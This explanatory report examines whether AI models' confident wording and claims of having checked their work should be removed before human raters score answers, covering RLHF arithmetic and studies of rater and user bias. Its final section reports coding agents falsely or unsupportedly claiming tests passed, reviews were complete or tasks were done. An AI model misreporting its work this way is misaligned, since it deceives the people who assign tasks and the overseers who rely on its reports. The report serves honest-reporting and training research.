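# Removing AI models' claims of confidence and correctness before human rating

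## Confidence claims, human ratings and the incentive to sound sure

Developers train AI language models partly on human judgment. People compare answers and pick the better one, and training makes the model more likely to produce the kind of answer they picked. If raters favor answers that sound sure, a model can score better by sounding sure, without becoming more accurate. Axios raised a related concern about ordinary users in *AI is still getting things wrong, more confidently than ever* (2026), which described false answers in "hyper-confident language" and warned that people who trust AI more catch fewer of its mistakes.

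One proposed remedy is to delete the confident wording before the rater sees the answer. Another is to leave it in and subtract points for it. Developers can also ask the model to give a probability separately from its answer and grade it with a proper scoring rule, a formula under which reporting one's true belief earns the best expected score.

### One answer, four wordings

A model that gives the capital of Mauritania can phrase the same answer in at least four ways:

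| Kind of wording | Example |
|---|---|
| Plain statement | It's Nouakchott. |
| Strengthener | I'm 100% certain it's Nouakchott. |
| Hedge | I'm not sure, maybe it's Nouakchott. |
| Verification claim | I checked two atlases, and it's Nouakchott. |

A strengthener is wording that expresses certainty, a hedge is wording that expresses doubt, and a plain statement has neither. The Nouakchott example, except for the atlases, comes from *Relying on the Unreliable* by Zhou, Hwang and colleagues (2024), which uses the linguists' term "weakener" for a hedge. *Are LLM-Judges Robust to Expressions of Uncertainty?* (2024) uses the same term, and lists "very confidently" as a strengthener and "I'm not sure" as a weakener.

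A verification claim is a model's statement that it has checked its work or succeeded, such as "all tests pass" after a programming task. Unlike a strengthener, it reports an event, so someone with a record of the model's actions could find out whether the event happened.

Zhou and colleagues collected 76 strengtheners and 105 hedges from model output, but also found phrases that fell between the two groups. Some participants relied on answers with these phrases and others did not.

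Readers also seem to rely on plain statements as much as on ones that express confidence. In a trivia game by Zhou and colleagues, 25 people saw only the opening words of an AI's answer and decided whether to rely on it or look the answer up. They relied on the AI nearly 90% of the time when the opening expressed confidence, and just as often when it was a plain statement. When the opening contained a hedge, they chose to look the answer up about 90% of the time. The game measured reliance rather than ratings, and all the participants were in the United States, but it suggests that deleting a hedge makes the remaining sentence sound confident.

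### Calibration

Calibration is the match between stated confidence and how often the answers are right. If a model says it is "80% sure" of a thousand answers and 800 are correct, it is calibrated at that level. To compute the usual summary figure, the expected calibration error, researchers group answers by stated confidence, take the gap between confidence and accuracy in each group, and average the gaps, giving larger groups more weight. A low calibration error does not imply that a model knows much. A model that is right on 60% of questions and says "60%" every time has no calibration error, but its stated confidence doesn't help a reader tell its good answers from its bad ones.

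Researchers use the term "linguistic calibration" for how well the certainty readers take from a model's words, rather than from numbers, matches its accuracy. Models in 2023 did poorly on it. Zhou and colleagues put 284 multiple-choice questions to nine models from OpenAI, Meta and Anthropic, using 49 different prompts, many of which asked for a level of certainty. Answers with strengtheners, such as "I'm certain", were right 53% of the time and answers with hedges 32%, while guessing would have given 25%. Strengtheners were therefore unreliable, though they did mark answers that were more likely to be right.

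Stated confidence can also differ from a model's internal confidence, meaning the probabilities it computes for its possible answers. *When Linguistic and Internal Confidence Diverge in Large Language Models* (2026) found that inserting cues of attitude before questions raised the confidence that models reported and weakened its correlation with their internal probabilities. Instructing the models to make the reported figure reflect those probabilities did not significantly change either result.

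Calibration can show in what a model chooses to answer, as well as in its wording. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) proposes a test of what it calls behavioral calibration, in which each question states a confidence target and the model should give the most useful response in which it has at least that much confidence. An auditor can then compare accuracy and error rates across targets without interpreting phrases like "fairly sure". The paper also argues that tests that mark answers only as right or wrong reward bluffing, which can produce overconfidence even when no human rater's preferences are involved.

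### From comparisons to habits

Reinforcement learning from human feedback turns raters' preferences into a model's habits. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) divides the basic procedure into three steps.

Developers first fine-tune a pretrained model on sample answers until it follows instructions. They keep an unchanged copy of this model, called the reference model, for comparison.

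Next, people compare pairs of answers to the same prompt, and a reward model learns to predict which one they will prefer. It gives each answer *y* to a prompt *x* a single number, the reward r(x, y). Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, describe the most popular way of linking these numbers to choices, the Bradley–Terry model:

P(rater prefers y₁ to y₂) = exp(r(x, y₁)) / [exp(r(x, y₁)) + exp(r(x, y₂))]

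Here, how often raters choose each answer depends only on the difference between the two rewards. If the difference is zero, they choose each answer half the time, and if it is 0.5, they choose the higher-scoring answer about 62% of the time.

In the last step the developers train the policy, which is the language model itself. The policy writes answers, the reward model scores them, and an optimizer adjusts the policy to maximize

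average reward − β × KL(policy ‖ reference)

The second term is a penalty for moving away from the reference model. Its size depends on the coefficient β and the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is the average of log(policy probability / reference probability) over the answers the policy generates. Rafailov and colleagues explain that without this penalty, the policy could drift into kinds of text on which the reward model is inaccurate, or collapse into a few high-scoring answers.

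OpenAI's InstructGPT, which set the pattern, used comparisons on 33,000 prompts to train its reward model and another 31,000 prompts to train its policy. Current recipes have more stages, including training on tasks where a program can check the result. Lambert describes human feedback as one component among several, largely concerned with style and preferences that are hard to quantify, which include confident wording.

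The training objective has an exact solution, which takes only a few lines to derive. Dividing the objective by −β turns the maximization into a minimization of the average of log(policy / reference) − r/β. That quantity equals the KL divergence between the policy and the distribution shown below, minus a term that the policy cannot affect. A KL divergence is never negative, and it is zero only when the two distributions are the same. The best policy is therefore

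policy(y | x) = reference(y | x) × exp(r(x, y)/β) / Z(x)

where Z(x) is whatever constant makes the probabilities sum to one. In short, policy ∝ reference × exp(reward/β). Direct preference optimization, the method that Rafailov and colleagues introduced, skips the separate reward model but aims at the same optimum, so the reasoning carries over.

Suppose two answers to the same question have identical content, but one adds a strengthener that earns extra reward. Dividing their probabilities cancels Z(x), so the odds of the strengthened answer over the plain one are the reference model's odds times exp(extra reward/β). With an extra reward of 0.5 and β = 0.1, the multiplier is e⁵, or about 148. If the reference model used the strengthener in 10% of its answers (odds of 1 to 9), the new odds are about 16.5 to 1, and the strengthener appears in about 94% of answers.

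The result depends on the ratio of the extra reward to β:

| Extra reward | Raters choosing that wording, all else equal | β | Odds multiplied by | Share of answers, starting from 10% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 52% | 0.1 | 2.7 | 23% |
| 0.1 | 52% | 0.02 | 148 | 94% |
| 0.5 | 62% | 0.5 | 2.7 | 23% |
| 0.5 | 62% | 0.1 | 148 | 94% |

If β is low enough, a preference among raters too slight for a small survey to detect can thus produce a near-universal habit in the model. The low value in the table is realistic, since Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026) trained a small Llama model with β = 0.02 in *Reward Bias Substitution*. They also point out that multiplying every reward by some factor has the same effect as dividing β by that factor, so a value of β means little unless the scale of the rewards is known. The formula gives the end point of training, and a run of a few hundred steps, like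 theirs, can stop well short of it.

The same arithmetic makes hedges rarer. If a hedge lowers the reward by 0.5 and β = 0.1, a hedge that appeared in 10% of the reference model's answers will appear in fewer than one in a thousand of the trained model's answers.

It also shows how a confident phrase can become less informative. Suppose a reference model says "I'm certain" in 20% of its right answers and 5% of its wrong ones, making the phrase four times as common in right answers. The raters' bonus is the same for right and wrong answers, so it multiplies the odds of the phrase by 148 in both cases. The phrase then appears in about 97% of right answers and 89% of wrong ones. A reader can no longer learn much from it, although the model's knowledge has not changed.

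*Calibration Collapse Under Sycophancy Fine-Tuning* (2026) adds a handwritten bonus of this kind to a reward, to imitate human raters. It uses a list of eleven expressions, including "certainly", "definitely" and "no doubt". The bonus is the fraction of the list that an answer contains, capped at 0.5, so an answer with six of the expressions gets the maximum.

Real models show some sign of the habit. Zhou and colleagues compared three members of the GPT-3 family. The base model and the version fine-tuned on instructions used more hedges than strengtheners, while the version with feedback training did the opposite. Llama 2 showed the same reversal between its base and chat models, but that comparison cannot separate the effect of feedback training from that of the fine-tuning before it.

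### Influence activity

Economists studied a similar problem inside firms in the 1980s. Milgrom (1988), in *Employment Contracts, Influence Activities, and Efficient Organization Design*, argued that when managers have discretion over decisions that affect employees, the employees will waste time trying to sway them, and that a well-designed organization limits this discretion. Influence activity is effort spent on changing an evaluator's opinion instead of improving the work evaluated. Milgrom and Roberts (1988) traced it to people having a stake in the decisions that depend on their information, as they often do. One of their remedies is to limit those people's access to the decision maker. Milgrom and Roberts (1990) explain that simply resolving to ignore persuasion does not work well, because once useful information has arrived the decision maker will want to act on it, and everyone can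 foresee this. They acknowledge that restricting communication leaves available information unused and makes some decisions worse. Deleting a model's confidence claims before rating applies the same remedy by limiting what reaches the rater. The parallel holds even if the model intends nothing, since training reinforces whatever wording scored well.

### The argument for stripping

Stripping means deleting or neutralizing words that express confidence, hedges, or claims to have checked the answer before people rate it. The edit changes only the copy that the rater sees. The argument for stripping depends on five premises.

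1. Confident wording raises ratings independently of accuracy. Given two answers with the same content, raters score the surer-sounding one higher on average. The gap could come from a liking for strengtheners, a dislike of hedges, or less careful checking, since raters miss more factual errors in assertive answers, as Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023) found in *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*.

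2. Training turns this into a habit. The reward model picks up the raters' lean, and the policy shifts toward the favored wording by the factor exp(extra reward/β), on questions where it is right and on questions where it is wrong.

3. The wording can be removed without distorting the rating. An editor, whether a fixed rule or another language model, can take out the claims of confidence and leave the substance alone, including any "may" or "probably" that belongs to the substance, as in a weather forecast. The rater then gives the score that the substance deserves. A penalty does not depend on this premise, because raters go on seeing the full answer.

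4. Removal ends the incentive and does not move it. Wording that no rater sees earns no extra reward, so its multiplier is e⁰ = 1 and the policy keeps the reference model's rate of use. The premise also says that the pressure does not shift to some other surface feature that raters like, such as length or a polished layout. Lamparth and colleagues named that kind of shift reward bias substitution, or bias substitution for short.

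5. Honest expression of uncertainty survives. After training, the model still says "I'm not sure" to its users when it has reason to be unsure, and its hedges and strengtheners still help them tell its weaker answers from its stronger ones.

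## Does confident wording raise human ratings when accuracy is the same?

According to the first premise, a rater who sees two answers with the same content will give the surer-sounding one a higher score. A direct test would change only the words of confidence and then collect ratings, and few researchers have run one. Most have asked people a neighboring question, such as whether they think an answer is correct. The results depend on which of four things the researchers measured:

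| Measure | Question for the participant | Connection to training |
|---|---|---|
| Overall rating | How good is this answer, or which of these two is better? | Reward models learn from it |
| Perceived accuracy | How likely is this answer to be correct? | Affects the rating if raters care about correctness |
| Errors noticed | Does this answer contain a factual mistake? | An error that raters miss cannot lower the rating |
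| Reliance | Would you use this answer or look it up yourself? | Concerns users, and raters seldom face the question |

### Assertive answers and overlooked errors

In one experiment, Hosking and colleagues measured both the overall ratings crowdworkers gave and the errors they noticed. They had five language models summarize news articles, write product descriptions and answer how-to questions, and added a style instruction to some of the requests. One instruction told the model to respond "authoritatively, assertively and persuasively", as if it knew the topic very well. Another told it to be cautious, defensive and uncertain. A third asked for simple language and a fourth for complex language, while a baseline set of requests had no style instruction. The crowdworkers saw the requests and the answers but not the style instructions.

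Separate groups of annotators judged the 1,500 answers. One group scored overall quality from 1 to 5, using whatever criteria they thought important. Another marked errors and was advised to check facts on Wikipedia or Google. A third scored how assertive and how complex each answer was.

Telling a model to sound sure can change how often it is right, as well as how it sounds. Hosking and colleagues therefore labeled 300 examples themselves and used their own labels as the standard. Leaving out refusals, they compared how many answers contained a factual error according to each set of labels:

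| Instruction to the model | Crowdworkers' labels | Authors' labels |
|---|---|---|
| Be cautious and uncertain | 7.1% | 12.5% |
| None | 4.3% | 20.3% |
| Be assertive | 2.2% | 24.6% |

The crowdworkers reported the most errors in the cautious answers and the fewest in the assertive ones, the reverse of the actual order. The error rate they reported for assertive answers was about a tenth of the authors' rate, while for cautious answers it was more than half. The same thing happened with answers that misrepresented the text in the request, such as a news article.

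This is good evidence that an assertive manner makes people overlook errors, though the exact figures are uncertain. Each of the five conditions had only about 60 of the 300 examples, so an error rate of 12.5% is fewer than ten answers. The authors also knew what they were looking for and acknowledge that their labels are not strictly unbiased.

The evidence on overall ratings is weaker. Assertive answers scored slightly higher than the baseline, and cautious answers scored lowest. Across the answers, quality had a correlation of 0.68 with assertiveness and 0.53 with complexity. Hosking and colleagues point out that the causal direction is unclear, since people may judge an answer to be more assertive because it is good. This is more likely because they asked people, under the heading "Persuasiveness", how "assertive and persuasive" the response was, and a good answer is usually persuasive.

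The instructions also changed the content of the answers. When asked how to make sloe gin, one model given the cautious instruction said it did not know much about that and explained how to make regular gin instead. A rater could mark this down for answering the wrong question rather than for expressing doubt. Given the assertive instruction, the same model wrote a recipe in an assertive manner but never claimed to be certain, so deleting phrases like "I'm certain" would not have changed it.

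Overlooked errors can raise ratings only to the extent that raters mark texts down for errors. In an earlier experiment in the same paper, Hosking and colleagues collected quality scores and error labels for 900 texts and estimated how much each type of error lowered the score. Refusing a reasonable request lowered it most, while factual errors and misrepresentations of the request lowered it much less. Confident wording that hides factual errors therefore removes only a small deduction, at least for crowdworkers who set their own criteria.

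Answers can also get high ratings without being assertive. At the same level of quality, answers from Cohere's Command 52B were less assertive than answers from Meta's Llama 2 13B. Meta had trained Llama 2 with reinforcement learning from human feedback, while Cohere had fine-tuned Command on preference scores. Hosking and colleagues offer this as preliminary evidence that the reinforcement learning raised assertiveness more than quality, but the two models also differed in other ways.

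### What annotators chose

Zhou and colleagues searched for strengtheners and hedges in four datasets of paired texts, where annotators had already chosen between the texts in each pair. The datasets cover summaries, conversations with assistants, and answers based on web searches, and the OpenAssistant project had used them to train an open-source reward model. One dataset has "synthetic" in its name, so some of the choices may not have been made by people.

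Zhou and colleagues found strengtheners in 2.72% of the texts annotators chose and 2.95% of those they rejected. The difference was small but statistically significant, and the opposite of what the researchers expected. Hedges appeared in 4.47% of chosen texts and 5.02% of rejected ones. In direct comparisons, annotators chose plain texts 9% more often than texts with strengtheners. They chose hedged texts 9% less often than plain ones and 8% less often than texts with strengtheners.

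Zhou and colleagues conclude that annotators are biased against doubt but not in favor of certainty. The figures support the absence of a bias toward certainty well, since strengtheners did about as badly against plain texts as hedges did. The claim of a bias against doubt depends on hedges having lost to strengtheners as well.

However, the datasets do not hold accuracy constant. When Zhou and colleagues tested nine models, hedged answers were right much less often than answers with strengtheners. If the same is true of the texts in the datasets, some of the annotators' apparent bias against hedged answers is good judgment, because those answers were wrong more often.

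Even a 9% preference for confident wording can be enough to change a model. If "9% more often" means 109 choices against 100, the Bradley–Terry formula gives a difference in reward of ln 1.09, or about 0.09. Training to the optimum then divides the odds of a hedge by 2.4 when β = 0.1, and by about 74 when β = 0.02.

The reward model itself reacted much more strongly than the annotators. Zhou and colleagues gave it questions about capital cities, followed by only the opening words of a reply, such as "I think it's". They compared its scores with how often people in their trivia game relied on the same kinds of opening:

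| Opening words | Average reward | People relying on it |
|---|---|---|
| Plain statement | 4.03 | 86% |
| Strengthener | 0.82 | 89% |
| Hedge | −1.86 | 10% |

The reward model scores a plain statement 5.9 points higher than a hedge. By the Bradley–Terry formula, this gap implies that raters would choose the plain statement about 360 times for every time they chose the hedge. No preference in the human choices is nearly that strong. The reward model probably exaggerates partly because it learned from complete texts but was tested on fragments without an answer. The direction of the scores is more trustworthy than their size, and it matches the datasets, where plain statements also rank first and hedges last.

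### A certainty bonus and a doubt penalty

Raters who prefer confident answers may be scoring strengtheners above plain statements (a certainty bonus) or scoring hedges below plain statements (a doubt penalty). An experiment that compares only confident answers with doubtful ones cannot distinguish the two, because a strengthener beats a hedge in both cases. However, a model trained on the ratings would learn different habits from a certainty bonus than from a doubt penalty.

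Suppose a reference model uses a strengthener in 10% of its answers, a hedge in another 10% and a plain statement in the rest. With β = 0.1, a bonus or penalty of 0.2 has these effects at the optimum:

| | Strengthener | Plain statement | Hedge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reference model | 10% | 80% | 10% |
| After training with a certainty bonus | 45% | 49% | 6% |
| After training with a doubt penalty | 11% | 88% | 1.5% |

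With the bonus, the model starts to use more strengtheners. A developer can counter this by deleting strengtheners before the rater sees them or by subtracting 0.2 from the score of each answer that has one. Either step restores the original proportions.

With the penalty, the share of strengtheners rises by just one percentage point, but most of the hedges disappear. An audit that counted only strengtheners would therefore miss the problem. Deleting strengtheners would achieve nothing, since they scored no higher than plain statements. Subtracting points for them would push the model further toward plain statements, which people in Zhou and colleagues' game relied on just as much as strengtheners.

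To remove a doubt penalty, the developer has to stop hedges from lowering scores. The developer can delete hedges from the rater's copy, but this turns an answer that the model had flagged as doubtful into a plain statement. If the answer is wrong, the rater then judges it as harshly as any other wrong answer, and the model gets no credit for the warning. The developer can also reward hedges on wrong answers, but this requires knowing which answers are wrong.

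The evidence suggests that expressing doubt lowers overall ratings more than expressing certainty raises them. The datasets show no sign that certainty raises ratings, and in Hosking and colleagues' experiment, cautious answers scored lowest while assertive ones scored only slightly above the baseline. Raters' failure to notice errors is a separate effect that neither remedy clearly addresses, because it results from the manner of the whole answer.

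### Perceived accuracy

Experiments on perceived accuracy come closer to changing the wording alone. In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024) had people estimate the probability that a model's answer was correct. GPT-3.5, PaLM 2 and GPT-4o answered questions from a broad academic test and a trivia collection. Most participants didn't know enough to answer the academic questions, so they had to rely on the model's explanation. The researchers chose questions on which the models' internal confidence varied widely, and the models answered only 50% to 63% of them correctly.

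In the first experiment, 122 people read the models' default explanations and overestimated how often the answers were correct. In the second, 179 other people read explanations at three lengths and three levels of certainty: "I am not sure the answer is A", "I am somewhat sure the answer is A" and "I am sure the answer is A" (UC Irvine, 2025). Participants were significantly less confident in the answer at the low level of certainty than at the medium level, and less confident at the medium level than at the high level.

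Wording therefore changes how accurate people think an answer is. But none of the three levels was a plain statement, so the experiment doesn't show how much of the effect comes from confident wording raising ratings and how much from doubtful wording lowering them. The default explanations are the closest to plain statements, but they were read by different people than the other versions and differed from them in more than how much confidence they expressed.

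Longer explanations also raised people's confidence, even when the extra length did not improve accuracy. If an assertive answer is also longer, some of its advantage may come from its length.

The same data also support leaving honest confidence wording in place. When Steyvers and colleagues matched the wording to the model's internal confidence, so that it expressed doubt when its confidence was low, people estimated the accuracy of its answers better and got better at telling right answers from wrong ones. A rater who sees accurate hedges may therefore give more accurate ratings than one who sees none.

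A much larger experiment found a smaller effect. In *When Should I Trust This?*, Warren, Eser and colleagues (2026) showed each of 5,151 American users of AI one screenshot of a chatbot conversation about gardening, mathematics or medicine. Half the scenarios contained a wrong answer, such as advice to water a snake plant every day or a starting dose of a blood-pressure drug that was five times too high. Some screenshots had a label, a speech bubble or a percentage expressing high or low confidence. Others conveyed high or low confidence in the text itself, with phrases such as "Plant experts agree" or a suggestion to double-check.

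On a five-point scale, people who could not check the answers rated the accuracy of high-confidence answers at 3.77 on average and of low-confidence answers at 3.62, a difference of about a sixth of a standard deviation. Correctness made the same difference, with correct answers averaging 3.77 and incorrect ones 3.62.

Perceived accuracy did not differ significantly whether the confidence indicator was a phrase in the text, a label or a percentage. The comparison of high with low confidence leaves out the control group, which saw only the answer, so it also combines any gain from certainty with any loss from doubt. Overall, the judgments of people who saw an indicator often did not differ from the control group's.

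The people Warren and colleagues interviewed beforehand disagreed about what confidence meant. Some took "85%" as the probability that the answer was correct, others as the proportion of the answer that was accurate. One participant assumed that a very confident system had already double-checked its answer, so she would not need to. If raters think this way, confident wording gives them a reason not to look for errors, so they notice fewer.

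### Willingness to rely on the answer

Wording has its largest effects on reliance, but the case that expressing certainty adds to a plain statement is also weakest there. Of the 25 participants in Zhou and colleagues' study, 4% relied on "I'm not sure, maybe it's", 64% on "I believe it's", 84% on "I'm pretty confident it's" and 88% on "I'm sure it's". Each participant accounts for four percentage points, so the differences near the top mean little. Participants relied on plain statements about as often as on the most confident phrases, which leaves little room for expressions of certainty to increase reliance.

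Rathi, Jurafsky and Zhou (2025) repeated the game in *Humans overrely on overconfident language models, across languages*, using bilingual speakers of English and either French, German or Japanese. They recruited 45 people per language pair and gave them 30 questions in each language. Participants relied on answers with strengtheners 66% of the time in English, 55% in French, 62% in German and 79% in Japanese. They relied on plain statements even more, so expressing certainty again did not increase reliance compared with plain statements.

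The English figure is well below the 89% from the earlier game, although the task was nearly the same. So any percentage for how much people rely on confident answers depends heavily on the participants and the choice of phrases.

The same people were more likely to rely on a hedged answer in Japanese than in English. Japanese speakers hedge routinely, so a hedge in Japanese is weaker evidence of doubt. If developers measure how much English-speaking raters penalize doubt, the result may therefore be wrong for Japanese-speaking raters, and so may any correction based on it.

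Confidence does not always increase acceptance. Rathi and colleagues cite a 2025 experiment by Xu, Song and Lee in which medium levels of expressed uncertainty increased people's trust. *Humans incorrectly reject confident accusatory AI judgments* (Loconte, Monaro and colleagues, 2025) reports a stronger case, in which confidence appeared to reduce acceptance. In that study, 373 people judged whether written accounts of accidents, operations and missed deadlines were truthful. Each account came with the verdict of a fictitious lie detector, shown on a slider from −50 (certainly a lie) to 50 (certainly true). Participants gave their own verdict on an identical slider.

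The more confident the lie detector was, the further people's verdicts were from its own, especially when it called an account a lie. On average, people moved its verdicts of "lie" 19 points toward truthfulness, but its verdicts of "truthful" only 5 points toward lying. The authors suggest that people assume honesty by default and expect social consequences for calling someone a liar.

This result is weaker evidence of a backlash than it seems. Suppose a participant ignores the lie detector and always puts the slider at 10. That is 15 points from a hesitant accusation at −5 and 55 points from a confident one at −45, so the distance grows with the detector's confidence even though the participant ignores it. Participants paid some attention to the detector, since they told lies from truths much better when it was 89% accurate than when it was 54% accurate. But if they partly ignored it and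 were reluctant to accuse people of lying, that could produce most of the pattern. The experiment also expressed confidence with a slider instead of words, and accusing someone of lying is different from answering a factual question.

### When errors come to light

Psychologists have studied whether people prefer confident human advisers, and whether they still do after the adviser makes a mistake. Price and Stone (2004), in *Intuitive Evaluation of Likelihood Judgment Producers*, found that people preferred an overconfident financial adviser to a well-calibrated one. They attributed this to a "confidence heuristic", in which people take confidence as a sign of knowledge. Tenney, MacCoun and colleagues (2007), in *Calibration Trumps Confidence as a Basis for Witness Credibility*, found that an error hurt a witness's credibility more if the witness had been confident about it, and that afterward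 a less confident witness could seem more credible.

Sah, Moore and MacCoun (2013), in *Cheap Talk and Credibility*, found that the reversal depended on feedback about accuracy. When people received this feedback, they rated confident but inaccurate advisers low on credibility. When it was unavailable or costly, confident advisers had more influence whether or not they were right. People were also less interested in paying to see a confident adviser's track record, which would have revealed any errors that discredited the adviser.

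Experiments with AI mostly agree. Zhou and colleagues ran a longer version of their game, in which 25 new participants in each condition played 50 rounds and learned after each round whether the AI had been right. Participants gained a point for relying on a correct answer, lost a point for relying on a wrong one, and scored nothing for looking the answer up. When answers with strengtheners were always right and answers with hedges were always wrong, participants made the right choice 97% of the time. After about 20 rounds, they relied on 99% of the answers with strengtheners and about 1% of those with hedges.

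In another condition, the AI gave five wrong answers with strengtheners during the first 20 rounds. People relied on those wrong answers 73% of the time, and their overall success in those rounds was 76%. The AI then used strengtheners and hedges reliably for the remaining 30 rounds, but success rose only to 86%. When the AI instead hedged five correct answers early on, success was 66% at first and then rose to 98%. Overconfident errors did more lasting harm to people's ability to use the AI's wording. They also led people to trust hedged answers slightly more often, although every hedged answer in that condition was wrong.

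In Warren and colleagues' experiment, participants gave their first impressions and then learned whether the chatbot had been right. After that, the type of indicator no longer had a significant effect on trust, while correctness had a very large effect. Trust fell more for answers that had expressed high confidence (0.57 points on average) than for those that had expressed low confidence (0.41 points), partly because people had tended to view the confident answers more favorably at the start. The experiment shows that learning whether an answer was right cancels the initial advantage of confident wording. This is a weaker result than the reversal that Tenney and colleagues found for witnesses.

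All of these reversals depend on someone telling people the truth. In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026) varied whether participants got feedback on the correct answers. Participants answered questions about science, logic and probability, then discussed five of them with an AI assistant that argued for an assigned answer. The assistant was always right for some participants and always wrong for others. With feedback after each conversation, people trusted the always-right assistant 67% of the time and the always-wrong one 21%. Without feedback, the always-wrong assistant persuaded people 48% of the time, compared with 38% for the always-right one.

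Jones and colleagues did not vary how confident the assistant sounded, so their result is about exposure of errors in general. It suggests that people cannot reliably detect a bad adviser from the advice alone, even after several conversations. The same applies to a rater who compares two answers and moves on to the next pair, unless the rater checks the facts or the developer supplies them. Exposing errors may cancel the advantage of confidence in a courtroom or over months of using a chatbot, but it does little to correct ratings in a task where errors usually go unexposed.

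### From reliance to training ratings

Most of these experiments measured reliance or perceived accuracy, and neither is a good substitute for the ratings that train a model. In Zhou and colleagues' results, people relied on plain openings about nine times as often as on hedged ones, but annotators in the preference datasets chose plain texts over hedged ones only 9% more often. This difference makes sense because someone who decides to look up a hedged answer may still think it was good, since the hedge gave them information they needed.

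Participants in these experiments were mostly members of the public who saw one answer at a time, and in the trivia games they saw only its first few words. Raters who produce training data, by contrast, usually compare complete answers side by side, often with guidelines. Seeing two wordings together could make a needless "I'm absolutely certain" look like bluster, or make a hedge look weak. Hosking and colleagues suggest that trained and properly motivated annotators would reduce the biases they found, but they did not test this.

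A direct test would use a set of answers, half of them wrong, with each written as a plain statement, with a strengthener, and with a hedge. Raters would either choose between two versions of the same answer or score one version without seeing the others. Comparing each altered version with the plain one would show separately how much the strengthener raises ratings and how much the hedge lowers them. Including wrong answers would show whether raters still prefer confident wording when they could catch a mistake.

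Such a test would need many comparisons to rule out an effect that matters. If raters prefer one wording 62% of the time, about 140 comparisons give an 80% chance of detecting the preference at the usual 5% significance level. If they prefer it 52% of the time, the same chance requires about 4,900. Even a 52% preference can substantially change a model's behavior when β is low, so a small study that finds no difference is only weak evidence that the wording doesn't matter.

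The older results also come from models that developers have since replaced. Hosking and colleagues used models from 2023 that made factual errors in about a fifth of their ordinary answers, and the reward model that Zhou and colleagues tested is from the same period. Those error rates and reward scores are weak evidence about current systems. How people react to "I'm not sure" depends less on the model and may have changed less, although people who use chatbots every day have had time to decide how much to trust a chatbot's confidence.

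## Claims of having checked the work or succeeded

Unlike a confident tone, a verification claim reports an event, so it can be false. "I ran the tests and they pass" is false if the tests didn't run or didn't pass, and unsupported if the available records don't settle it. Such a claim may also be the most useful line in the answer. Whether the claim is true matters most for agents, which are models that carry out long tasks by editing files and running commands, because the person who assigned the task often reads only the final report.

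### Five hard cases

Whether a record of the model's actions could settle a statement is easier to decide in some cases than in others.

A rater can check a claim against an attached log instead of trusting it, but only if the log covers the whole claim. *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents* (Yang, He and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that ran a program for finding code errors, kept only the line "Checked 236 files in 144ms. No fixes applied." and reported "All clean." The line proved that the check had run, but not that the code was free of errors, and a later check found one.

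A rater who sees only the answer cannot tell a true claim from a false one when neither comes with evidence, so any increase in rating goes to both. If the developer kept a log of the agent's commands, they can still tell the two apart. The problem is then that the rater does not see the log, and the claim itself may be fine.

A false claim contradicts the record, as when an agent reports that tests passed after a failed run. Yang and colleagues distinguish this from an unsupported claim, which goes further than the record without contradicting it. They count both as unfaithful, but a missing test alone does not make a claim unfaithful.

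"I double-checked this" is harder to classify. When a chatbot without tools writes it, any second check left no log, so a developer can reasonably treat the sentence as an expression of confidence. An agent's claim may be checkable, because its commands would show whether it looked at a file again.

The phrase "which completes the proof" is a claim about the lines above it, which the reader already has. Deleting it removes no evidence, though it may make a finished proof look unfinished. By contrast, "The proof checker accepted this" is a verification claim, because the program either accepted the proof or didn't.

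### How often agents misstate success

Estimates range from about 2% to 80%, largely because researchers count different things. A 2026 analysis of 8,600 real coding sessions found severe misrepresentations of success in about 2% of them. Yang and colleagues used a much lower threshold and found at least one unfaithful claim in 37% of 435 work reports from real sessions, which they compared with records of the work. Unfaithful claims included a wrong count of to-do items and a fix that never reached the running software. The sessions came from public projects whose developers had agreed to logging, so the rate may differ inside companies.

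The highest figures come from a benchmark designed to make thorough work tedious. In *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents*, Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues (2026) asked agents built on twelve models to review collections of files and describe the scope of their review. They counted a file as read if even one line unique to it had reached the agent. Even by this standard, agents left at least one file unread in 68% of 1,140 runs. Another model compared each incomplete review with the list of unread files and judged whether the agent had disclosed the gap, not mentioned it or claimed the review was complete.

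| What counts as a misstatement | Material | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| Severe misrepresentation of success | 8,600 real coding sessions | About 2% of sessions |
| At least one false or unsupported claim | 435 reports from real sessions | 37% of reports |
| Explicit false claim of a complete review | 774 incomplete benchmark runs | 53% of runs |
| False claim of a complete review, or silence about the gap | The same 774 runs | 80% of runs |

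The last two rows are shares of incomplete reviews only, on tasks that Smyth and colleagues designed to provoke the behavior, so they are poor estimates of how often an ordinary report is false. They do show that the behavior is widespread, since the combined rate ranged from 59% for Claude Opus 5 to 96% for GPT-5.6-luna.

Developers now measure false reports themselves and publish some results in system cards, which describe the tests run on a new model. Smyth and colleagues note that Anthropic's cards for its Claude 5 models include scores for "false completion claims", and that OpenAI's card for GPT-5.6 lists "overclaiming success" among the misaligned behaviors in coding traffic. According to Digital Applied (2026), Anthropic's June 2026 card reports that 4.6% of Claude Fable 5's code summaries were dishonest, compared with 65.2% for the older Sonnet 4.6. Yet in the file reviews, Fable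 5 falsely claimed complete coverage in 39 of its 53 incomplete runs, so a model can evidently do well on one test of honest reporting and badly on another. New models also don't always improve on honesty in general. Anthropic describes its later Mythos 5.1 as "less honest under pressure" than recent Claude models, because it more often followed instructions to assert things it knew to be false.

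Agents seem to overstate what their work achieved more often than they make things up. Yang and colleagues also classified 339 claims that users had challenged and agents had then admitted were wrong or unsupported. Only 13 misstated what the agent had done or when, and 21 misstated the result of a check. In 69%, the agent overstated what its work had achieved, often after doing real work. One agent passed 225 tests, but pushed its changes to the wrong place and reported "Done." The sample includes only problems that users noticed, so the shares could be different among those they missed.

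*Can Coding Agents Be General Agents?* (2026) describes the same gap in business software, where an agent "almost always reported success" whether its solution was right or wrong. The paper points out that faulty code produces error messages, but breaking company policy usually doesn't. An agent trained on coding tasks may therefore learn to treat a task as complete once the code runs.

### Whether the claims earn reward

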